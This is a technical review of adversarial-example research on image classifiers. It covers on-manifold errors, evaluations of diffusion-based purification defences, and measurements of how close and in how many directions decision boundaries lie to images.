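Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples have non-zero probability under the data distribution and are therefore "merely generalization errors". Strictly, any single image has probability zero if images vary continuously, but a network's scores are continuous, so a clear error is surrounded by other errors that together have positive probability. One on-manifold adversarial example therefore means that the true error rate isn't exactly zero.

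Finding an on-manifold adversarial example doesn't show that the error rate is large enough to measure. Test error is an average over inputs, while an attack succeeds on any input with an error within reach, so test error can be low even when attacks succeed on every input. For example, suppose the errors on a k-dimensional manifold form small balls of radius η, spaced so that balls of radius 2η around the same centres would just cover the manifold. Every input is then within η of an error, but the errors make up only 2⁻ᵏ of the manifold, ignoring overlaps. That is about 0.1% for k = 10 and one in 67 million for k = 26.

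Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found that networks that make very few errors on random points can still have errors close to typical points. Their two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million random points and found no errors on another 20 million. They then ran PGD while keeping each point on its own sphere, so the true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

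They also proved that no classifier can do much better at a given error rate. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is the counterpart on a sphere of the isoperimetric result for noisy images. With n = 500, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.21 for one in a million and 0.41 for one in 10²⁰. Networks of three architectures came close to the limit throughout training, whenever they made enough errors to measure.

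One of these architectures shows how a network can be wrong in most directions and still pass every test. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies both spheres perfectly if every αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the wrong values average out. An attacker can instead move the point towards the axes with the worst values. With 50 million training points, the same architecture learned 500 correct values and had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

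The spheres support part of the third claim, because the only way to move on-manifold errors much further away is to make fewer of them. But the error rate needed to do this can be far too low for any test set to detect. The effect also depends on the manifold's dimension, and the search found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. Most estimates of the dimension for photographs are below 100, so the spheres may exaggerate the problem for natural images, although those estimates are probably too low.

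### Curves with a known label

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) objected that Stutz's and Gilmer's groups both put the classes on separate manifolds. Real classes can meet, as when a handwritten 7 is indistinguishable from a 1, and an error on such an image is easy to forgive. Kindermans and Staats built a dataset called Squiggles, in which the network must decide whether a curve crosses itself. The latent code determines 100 points along the curve, and a program uses these points to draw a 60 × 60 image and compute the correct label. The label is therefore known everywhere on the manifold, even after an attack.

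A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million curves classified 98.75% of test images correctly. A pixel perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. On-manifold attacks changed the latent code instead, and the most effective of the nine strengths tested left accuracy at 94.8%. That attack raised the error rate about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%, while the pixel attack raised it to 87%.

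An estimated 53% of ordinary test errors were within a very small latent distance of the true class boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. Errors from latent attacks were also closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary test errors. Errors from pixel attacks occurred at all distances, including on curves with an obvious crossing. So on this dataset, on-manifold adversarial examples resemble ordinary errors on hard inputs.

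The 5.2% is only a lower bound on the worst case, because PGD searches for any change to the curve that makes the network's answer differ from the original label. Such a change can add a real crossing, and then the network's new answer is correct. Stronger attacks changed the true label more often, and beyond a certain strength the network's accuracy rose again. An attack designed to find disagreements between the network's answer and the true label could find more errors.

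### Attacks on approximate manifolds

In contrast, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks are more successful than off-manifold ones. They approximated the manifold with a class-conditional generative model, running PGD on its latent code, and separately with the principal directions of variation within each class. In the second approach, they called perturbations along the highest-variance directions on-manifold and those along the lowest-variance directions off-manifold.

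The attack using the generative model reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for PGD on the pixels. PGD reduced accuracy further for ordinary networks on MNIST (3.9% against 10.7%) and ImageNet (zero against 0.26%). A small change in the latent code can produce a large change in the image, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, so the two attacks have different limits and their results aren't directly comparable.

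The second method uses the same L2 limit for both attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy when PGD was confined to the 500 directions of highest variance, and 22% when it was confined to the 500 of lowest variance. The network was therefore somewhat more vulnerable in high-variance directions, but these aren't the same as directions along the manifold. If CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 26, at least 474 of those 500 directions lead off the manifold at any given image. For an adversarially trained network, the paper concludes that high-variance attacks are stronger, but this conflicts with its accuracy figures for 1,000 directions, which are 66% under the high-variance attack and 59% under the low-variance one.

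| Data | What counts as on-manifold | True label after the attack | Ordinary error | Result of the on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, n = 500 | any point on the same sphere | known exactly | none in 20 million | nearest error 0.18 away on average |
| Squiggles | any image the program can draw | recomputed | 1.25% | 5.2% error |
| CIFAR-10, generative model | any output of the model for that class | assumed unchanged | 8.2% | 96.6% error |
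| CIFAR-10, principal directions | any step along the 500 directions of highest variance | assumed unchanged | 7.9% | 88% error |

Most of the disagreement is about definitions. The two approximations of the CIFAR-10 manifold allow images that no camera would produce, and nobody can recompute the true label. Where the manifold and the label are both known exactly, theory can at least partly explain why results differ, using factors such as the dimension of the manifold and whether the classes touch. An open factual question is how often a real photograph has a misclassified neighbour that is also a realistic photograph of the same class.

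### Splitting the risk into two parts

Even with an agreed manifold, one can't simply add up the on-manifold and off-manifold errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, define the adversarial risk as the share of inputs with an error within distance ε in any direction. The in-manifold risk counts only errors on the manifold, and the normal risk only errors reached by moving perpendicular to it. For a smooth manifold and a small enough ε, they prove that

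adversarial risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε).

To see where the terms come from, take a correctly classified input x with an error x′ within ε of it. Let x″ be the point on the manifold nearest to x′. Then x″ is at most ε from x′ and so at most 2ε from x. If the network misclassifies x″, then x contributes to the in-manifold risk. If it classifies x″ correctly, x″ has an error in a normal direction. The last term counts inputs that have no such error but are close to a point that has one.

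That term can account for nearly all of the risk because, as with the spheres, a small average risk can coexist with a large worst-case risk. Suppose the data lie on a line of length 1 and all belong to one class. The boundary is at height 1 above most of the line, but it drops to 0.05 at 100 evenly spaced places, each 0.0001 wide. With ε = 0.1, the in-manifold risk is zero and the normal risk is 1%, because the low stretches cover 1% of the line. But every point on the line is within about 0.05 of a low stretch of boundary, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

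If the normal risk is exactly zero, the last term is also zero, and only the standard and in-manifold risks remain. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that training against normal perturbations alone might be enough. In their tests on a circle and a flat square, training with random perturbations along the normal brought the normal risk close to zero. But these datasets have only one normal direction, and with thousands, random perturbations would rarely point in the worst one.

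### What on-manifold adversarial training achieves

If on-manifold errors are generalization errors, training on them should improve accuracy on unaltered images. Stutz and colleagues found this on FONTS, where on-manifold adversarial training reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST when they used the VAE-GANs. On both datasets, training on adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and other transformations restored the benefit and worked better than training on random ones. When a single generator covered all classes, on-manifold training slightly increased test error because the attack too often changed the true class. None of these training methods made the networks noticeably more robust to ordinary attacks.

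Xiao's group found the same lack of protection on larger datasets. The table shows accuracy on clean images, under PGD attacks on the pixels, and under PGD attacks on the latent code.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: pixel attack | CIFAR-10: latent attack | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: pixel attack | ImageNet: latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
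| Pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% | 78.1% | 0.03% | 27.5% |
| Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Each kind of training mostly protects against the attack it uses. Latent training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 3 on ImageNet. A poor generator could explain the drop on CIFAR-10, since training on unrealistic or mislabeled images should reduce accuracy. Training on both attacks protected against pixel attacks about as well as training on pixel attacks alone, and on ImageNet it also raised clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

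Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, estimate each class's manifold and its tangent directions without a generative network. They build a weighted graph that connects nearby training images, then derive the estimates from the functions that vary most smoothly over it. This lets them project a perturbed image back onto the manifold of its class. They also express the resulting adversarial examples as combinations of changes that people can understand.

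### Distance to the boundary in high-variance directions

If on-manifold robustness reflects generalization and off-manifold robustness doesn't, distance to the boundary should predict test accuracy only when measured along the manifold. Mouton (2024) tested a version of this in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, using a public benchmark with eight sets of networks. The networks in each set share a dataset but differ in settings such as depth and weight decay. For each network, he averaged the boundary distance over up to 5,000 training images, then checked whether networks with larger average distances had higher test accuracy.

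His "constrained margin" is the distance to the boundary when the image can move only along the few principal components that explain the most variance in the training data. To first order, it equals

( fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ) / ‖ P (∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)) ‖,

where i is the predicted class, j a rival class, and P the projection onto those components. An automatic rule chose between three and eight components per dataset. For the final measurements he used a version of DeepFool confined to the same directions.

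The rank correlation with test accuracy averaged 0.66 for constrained margins and 0.19 for unrestricted ones. If no networks tie, constrained margins put about 83% of pairs in the right order and unrestricted margins about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. On two sets, constraining the margins raised the correlation from about −0.2 to 0.8. The correlation averaged 0.53 for distances measured in the networks' first hidden layer, which beat constrained margins on two sets. On one of these, even unrestricted margins did better than constrained ones (0.44 against 0.22).

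Searching fewer directions doesn't alone explain the improvement. In the two sets where Mouton checked this, distances measured along ten lower-variance components or ten random ones predicted accuracy much less well than distances along the first ten. Adding more components gradually lowered the correlation to that of the unrestricted distance.

This is good evidence that the nearest boundary is a poor guide to how well a network generalizes, and it uses ordinary image datasets and no generative model. It is only indirect evidence about the manifold, because three to eight fixed directions can't describe a curved surface of perhaps 26 dimensions. The perturbations were also clearly visible, often blacking out parts of a CIFAR-10 image, so the perturbed images weren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

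### Transfer of manifold-anchored perturbations

Networks that generalize well should agree about most natural images, so their boundaries may be more alike near the manifold than far from it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) uses this reasoning to attribute poor transfer between networks to attacks that drift off the manifold. Before each gradient calculation, its method passes the altered image through an "anchoring" operation meant to suppress off-manifold changes. The attacker has no access to the target networks, so the method chooses the attack's starting point by testing it on slightly varied copies of the network used to create the perturbations.

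They created perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on 12 other ImageNet networks. Across 16 combinations of existing attacks, the average success rate rose from 22.5% to 39.3%. For plain PGD, the rate rose from 15.2% to 20.2% with anchoring alone, to 20.0% with the new starting point alone, and to 28.6% with both.

The default anchoring operation resizes the image, which requires no knowledge of what natural images look like. Resizing removes fine detail, and attackers had already used random resizing to improve transfer. The main results therefore show that perturbations transfer better when they don't depend on fine detail, whether or not they are closer to the manifold. When Liu and colleagues replaced resizing with diffusion models, some of the models raised the success rate by another four to five points. This is somewhat better evidence for the manifold explanation, since diffusion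 models learn from natural images, but they also remove fine detail.

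## Does moving inputs back to the data manifold remove the vulnerability?

If a perturbation fools a classifier because of its off-manifold part, removing that part should restore the right answer. Defences known as adversarial purification attempt this by using a generative model to replace each input with a similar but more natural image, which an ordinary classifier then labels. Although these defences were designed to protect classifiers, their results also bear on the off-manifold view once we spell out what the prediction assumes.

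### What the prediction assumes

Write the whole system as g(f(x)), where f is the purifier and g the classifier. Purification stops every small perturbation if three things are true:

1. Every image that the purifier produces lies on the data manifold.
2. The purified version of a slightly perturbed image still shows the original class.
3. The classifier labels every image on the manifold correctly.

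When an attack succeeds against a purifier and classifier together, inspecting the purified image could reveal what failed. If the image isn't natural, the purifier has a poor model of the manifold. If it is a natural image of a different class, the purifier changed the class. If it is a natural image of the right class, the classifier has made an on-manifold error. Only this last failure counts against the off-manifold view, because the classifier is wrong even though the image is on the manifold. Re-evaluations of purifiers generally report accuracy without separating these failures, so most of the evidence is indirect.

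Even a perfect projection leaves the on-manifold part of a perturbation in place, and an attacker who knows about the projection can keep the whole perturbation on the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold attacks that Shamir's group ran needed an average L2 length slightly above 1.74, the maximum that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. If their autoencoder approximates the data manifold well, a perfect projection should protect many images at this limit, but not all.

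### How purifiers map an image back

*MagNet* (2017) trains an autoencoder on ordinary images only and gives the classifier the autoencoder's reconstruction of each input. PixelDefend, from Song's group, moves the input to a more probable image nearby. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator that turns a short code into an image. It searches for a code whose image is close to the input, and the classifier labels that image.

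DiffPure, by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, adds random noise to the input and then has a diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

√α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where z is standard normal noise and α is about 0.9 in the usual CIFAR-10 setting. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, and too much destroys the content that identifies the class.

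Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the theorem doesn't establish how close they get. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per value, more than five times the 8/255 limit. But the noise has the same standard deviation along any single direction, so a perturbation of length 1.74 still shifts the image by about ten standard deviations. The noise alone therefore can't hide the largest perturbations, and the denoising has to remove them.

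### Accuracy when the attack includes the purifier

A fair test attacks the purifier and the classifier together. *MagNet* reports that an attack trained on its purifier fooled the defence every time. The defence was designed for attackers who do not know the purifier's weights, but *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) found it not robust even against them. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

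Diffusion purifiers are harder to test. Computing exact gradients through their many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and their random noise makes the gradients vary from run to run. Nie's group approximated the gradients to save memory and reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process. Under the same kind of PGD attack, DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy with the approximate gradients and 46.84% with the direct ones.

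Later papers report similar results, with 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024) and 48.05% in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). *DiffBreak* presents its figure as a large drop from an earlier 62.11%, but that number is for a version of DiffPure with extra training. The paper that reported 62.11% also measured 48.93% for plain DiffPure under its strongest attack. Small differences mean little because *DiffBreak* used only 256 test images per dataset and *NADD* (2026), a newer diffusion defence, used 512.

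A randomised defence can also give different answers to the same image, so its measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Kassis and colleagues purified each image eight or ten times and used two rules. One counts an image as correct if the most common label is right, and the other only if every label is right. The second rule is very strict, since a system that is right 90% of the time passes ten independent tries only 35% of the time. The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained network that Lee and Kim or Nie's group list for each architecture. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

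| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure, first report | One purification | Most common label | Every label right | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6% | 46.8% | – | – | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | about 71% | 51.1% | 39.5% | 17.2% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 38.7% | – | – | 39.1% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.4% | – | 29.7% | 12.1% | 39.3% |
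| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.2% | – | 32.8% | 21.1% | 35.5% |

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with one purification is about 19 points behind adversarial training, and with a majority vote it is about 30 points behind. On ImageNet, DiffPure with one purification is roughly level with adversarial training, and with a majority vote it is 3 to 10 points behind. The ImageNet gaps are less certain because the attacks weren't identical across columns.

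Newer purifiers have better reported results, and the tests have improved. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for instance, uses 200 attack steps with exact gradients averaged over 20 noise draws. Still, there is reason to doubt a high accuracy when it is first reported. MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, had a first reported accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test did not compute gradients through the guidance. With correct gradients, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote.

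### Protection from randomness

Some of the remaining robustness comes from the noise rather than from projection. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise values the purifier would use. DiffPure's standard method adds noise before denoising and at each denoising step. When the attacker knew only the noise added beforehand, this method kept a significant share of its robustness, but a version with deterministic denoising lost almost all its robustness. When the attacker knew all the noise, the standard method also lost most of its robustness.

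Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the same effect. Fixing the noise in advance reduced robust accuracy from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. The most damaging perturbations for two different noise draws had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, so an attack designed for one draw mostly fails under another. Averaging gradients over many draws, the usual remedy, produced perturbations whose similarity to the best one for a given draw was still only 0.17.

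Liu and Wei call this part of the robustness gradient masking rather than genuine robustness. That may be too harsh, because if the worst directions differ so much between draws, there may be no small perturbation that works for most of them, and an attacker who can't predict the noise is at a real disadvantage. Either way, the protection doesn't come from removing the off-manifold part of the perturbation, so it neither supports nor undermines the off-manifold view. DiffPure's early success was therefore much weaker evidence for that view than it seemed.

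### How much of the perturbation remains

With the noise fixed, one can measure how much the purifier shrinks a perturbation r:

shrinkage rate = ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ / ‖r‖.

A rate of 1 means that the perturbation doesn't shrink, and 0 means that it disappears. The comparison is with the purified clean image f(x) because purification doesn't restore the original. Liu and Wei found that purification increased the average L2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation. This is compatible with the off-manifold view, which only requires the purified image to be a natural image of the right class.

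More noising steps shrink random perturbations further and make the system more robust, as these CIFAR-10 results from Liu and Wei show:

| Noising steps | Shrinkage rate | Robust accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

They could predict the accuracy without attacking the purifier. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255, so the system should resist attacks on roughly those images whose smallest adversarial perturbation without the purifier is larger than that. The predicted accuracy was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For two other denoising methods, the predictions were 40.9% (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% (measured 10.9%).

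Their theory says that the purifier mainly shrinks off-manifold directions. If the data follow a normal distribution, a small denoising step of size h multiplies a deviation along a direction of variance σ² by

1 − h/σ².

With h = 0.005, ten steps leave 95% of a deviation along a direction of variance 1, but only 0.1% along a direction of variance 0.01. In real diffusion models, random perturbations shrank strongly at the start of denoising and very little later, which is consistent with only their on-manifold parts remaining. This was not checked against a separate estimate of the manifold, so the evidence for selective shrinkage is indirect.

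A perfect projection would shrink a random perturbation to √(k/n) of its length, which is 0.09 for CIFAR-10 with k = 26. The measured 0.231 would require k to be about 164. Either the purifier removes only some of the off-manifold part or the manifold has more dimensions than nearest-neighbour estimates indicate. An incomplete projection would explain part of the shortfall and still be consistent with the off-manifold view.

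Purification can also discard useful information. In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.1% to 85.9%. When Lee and Kim placed a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%, although Nie's group had reported a gain from the same combination. The drop makes sense if adversarial training had already made the classifier less sensitive to off-manifold changes, so that purification had less to remove but still discarded useful information.

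### Attacks on the purifier and errors on the manifold

A purifier is itself a neural network, and small changes to its input can steer its output. Kassis and colleagues argue that attacks with accurate gradients do this, and they prove that such an attack shifts the distribution of purified images towards ones that the classifier gets wrong. They conclude that purification doesn't project onto the natural manifold, but their proof doesn't establish whether the misclassified outputs lie off the manifold or are natural images. The outputs would count against the off-manifold view only if they were natural images of the right class.

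Liu, Liu and colleagues trained DiffPure's purifier to remove adversarial perturbations as well as random noise. Under their strongest attack, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 55.8%, and accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the random noise used in purification. The classifier stayed the same, so at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the purifier. The purifier may also have learned to avoid producing natural images that this classifier gets wrong, since the training perturbations were chosen to fool a classifier.

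Smooth perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together, defeat standard diffusion purifiers almost completely. Kassis and colleagues limited these perturbations by visible similarity instead of a norm, and accuracy fell to 3.1% or less even with a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under the same kind of attack and much better results for its own method. It suggests that these perturbations survive purification because they resemble the variation in natural images. If so, they may exploit errors on or near the manifold. The perturbations can also be larger than the usual limits allow, so these results can't be compared directly with the figures in the table.

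An attack on Defense-GAN provides the most direct evidence of on-manifold errors. Athalye's group found images that the generator could produce and that were very close to MNIST digits, but that the classifier labelled differently. A perfect projection onto the generator's outputs would leave these images unchanged, so in principle the attack reduces the defence's accuracy to zero. In practice, Defense-GAN's search was imperfect and often returned a different image, which is partly why the defence kept 55% accuracy. These errors would count against the off-manifold view if the generator produced only natural digits, but nobody has shown that it does.

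Squiggles, the dataset of computer-drawn curves, avoids this problem because its manifold is known exactly. Pixel attacks did far more damage on this dataset than the on-manifold attacks tested, so a perfect projection that preserved the class would probably have removed most of the vulnerability. No comparable test exists for photographs, because nobody can project onto their true manifold.

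## How near the boundary is, and in how many directions

Researchers can put bounds on the distance from an image to a large network's decision boundary, but they can't compute it exactly. The number of directions that lead to a nearby boundary also matters, because a boundary shaped like a small pocket, a sharp spike or a broad wall can be the same distance from an image.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and line searches

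An attack gives a tight upper bound only if it looks for the shortest perturbation that works. PGD shows only whether the boundary lies within a fixed limit. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, therefore measured distances with DeepFool, and they report that slower attacks generally find very similar perturbations. Paiton and colleagues instead minimize

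1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

over perturbations δ that keep every pixel value valid and make the network choose a wrong class. L is the loss for the correct class, and a binary search sets κ, the penalty on length.

Formal verification gives lower bounds on the distance from an input x to the decision boundary. Let f be the predicted class's score minus another class's score. If one can prove that f changes by at most K per unit of distance, the boundary between the two classes is at least f(x)/K away. For a linear classifier with f(x) = w·x + b, K is ‖w‖ and the bound is exact. For a deep network, the provable K is usually much larger than the actual slope, so the bound underestimates the distance.

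We can compute the exact distance to the decision boundary for small networks of rectified linear units, which are linear once we fix which units are active. Solving a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for each unit's state, finds the shortest successful perturbation and proves that no shorter one exists. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) cites work by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake that checks minimum distances this way. Each unit whose state is uncertain doubles the number of possible activation patterns, so the method is impractical for large networks.

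One can also pick a direction and move along it until the label changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did this on MNIST in steps of 0.05 in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. The boundary was closest in the direction of an adversarial example, at an average L2 distance of 1.64 for one neural network. It was further away towards the nearest test image of another class, and furthest in random directions. This method also gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary, and it can miss a region thinner than the step size.

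### Distances on CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly, ten per class. The networks were a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and another trained adversarially with perturbations of L2 size 0.5. The table shows the share of images whose boundary is further away than a given L2 length. These shares are the paper's accuracy figures divided by the accuracy on unaltered images. The "tenth direction" is the last of ten perpendicular directions found one after another.

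| L2 length | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The median distance is therefore about 0.1 for the ordinary network and, by interpolation, about 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. A perturbation of L2 length 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale.

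Images of different classes are much further apart. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, report a minimum L-infinity distance of 0.22 between CIFAR-10 classes. For a randomly oriented flat boundary, the L2 distance is about √(2n/π) times the L-infinity distance, or 44 times for CIFAR-10. By this conversion, the L2 medians correspond to L-infinity distances of roughly 0.002 and 0.018, about a hundredth and a twelfth of 0.22.

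The classes are therefore far enough apart that the boundary doesn't have to be this near. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image in the L-infinity norm would have a boundary at least 0.11 from every training image, though it would classify new images poorly.

The eightfold difference on CIFAR-10 shows that later forms of adversarial training move the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2017 that adversarial training barely moves it, but they were probably testing an early form that used weaker attacks. They measured in the direction of an attack on an ordinary MNIST network and found that this network's boundary and an adversarially trained network's boundary were only 0.63 apart on average.

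### Counting perpendicular directions

To estimate how many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary, Tramèr and colleagues looked for sets of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool the network. For a flat boundary at distance d, there is an exact limit. As with random noise, a step of length ε along a unit vector rᵢ reaches the boundary only if u·rᵢ is at least d/ε, where the unit vector u points straight at the boundary. For perpendicular vectors r₁, …, r_k, the squares of these products add up to at most 1, so

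k ≤ (ε/d)².

Vectors spaced evenly around u, all at the same angle to it, reach this limit, rounded down and capped at n. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a similar construction for the L-infinity norm, in which k perpendicular directions can each have 1/√k of the best possible alignment with the signs of the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues perturbed MNIST images by an L2 distance of 5 and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that made a fully connected network misclassify an image. The most vulnerable images had more than 200. About 25 of the 44 directions also caused errors in a deeper network. Random combinations of the directions caused errors 99% of the time in the first network and 89% in the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the average was only 15 directions, 2 of which also worked on the second network.

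These counts depend heavily on the chosen length ε. By the formula, halving ε would leave about a quarter of the directions. A length of 5 is also large, since a step of about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class was enough to cross a logistic regression classifier's boundary.

Paiton and colleagues found another problem with Tramèr's method, which clips pixel values to the valid range after constructing the perturbations and so changes their directions. When they checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was still perpendicular. Vectors can be linearly independent without being perpendicular, so this casts doubt on the exact counts more than on the conclusion that there are many directions.

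### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues searched only for perturbations that keep pixel values within their allowed limits. They found the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions, and the search reached that number for all 100 CIFAR-10 images they tested, so the true number of directions may be much larger.

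The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. Interpolation from the table puts the median distance in the tenth direction at less than twice that in the first, for both networks. Changes became noticeable to the eye at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

If the boundaries were flat, an exact search of this kind would find at most nine directions, one for each rival class. The first perturbation would point straight at the nearest boundary, and every direction perpendicular to it would run parallel to that boundary. Finding 50 directions suggests that the boundaries are not flat at this scale, although a search that misses the shortest perturbation can also find extra directions.

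To measure how far away the boundary is between the 50 directions, they drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by each set of perturbations and located the boundary along each one by binary search. As they added dimensions, the average distance rose smoothly but less than proportionally, with most of the increase over the first few dimensions. In a few cases the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave very similar results with ordinary training.

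These averages are probably too low, because they leave out every random direction that reached the edge of the valid pixel range before the boundary. For the ordinary network, this omission could exclude as many as 60% of the directions. On MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white, it excluded about 90% of directions in six-dimensional subspaces, and the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for over 95% of images.

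Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results refute both the pocket hypothesis of Szegedy's group, in which adversarial examples are isolated, and a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. The CIFAR-10 results are strong evidence against tiny pockets and single spikes, since neither would be close to the image in 50 perpendicular directions and in many directions between them. But 50 dimensions are less than 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and the search chose those in which the boundary is closest.

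They also recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions, and used entropy to measure how evenly these classes were mixed. The average entropy over the ten original classes rose from 1.52 for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 1.70 for the adversarially trained one. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from 4.6 equally common neighbouring classes to 5.5. The entropy rose most for deer (1.41 to 1.98) and fell for birds and ships. For the WideResNet, it rose for only six of the ten classes.

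Paiton and colleagues take the more even mix of classes as a sign that nearby classes are less related in meaning after adversarial training. Entropy alone doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on which classes are in the mix.

### Noise around adversarial examples

Bell tested how stable an adversarial example's new class is under normally distributed noise. He defined an image's 0.7-persistence as the largest standard deviation σ of the noise up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep the image's predicted class. If the boundary is flat and at distance d from the image, the 0.7-persistence is 1.9d.

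| Dataset and network | Ordinary images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer, strong weight penalty | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, no hidden layer, weak weight penalty | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet goldfinches, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet goldfinches, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

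In the larger networks, adversarial examples were much less stable than ordinary images. The smallest networks were the exception because, Bell explains, fooling them took such large perturbations that the altered images were often more stable than ordinary ones.

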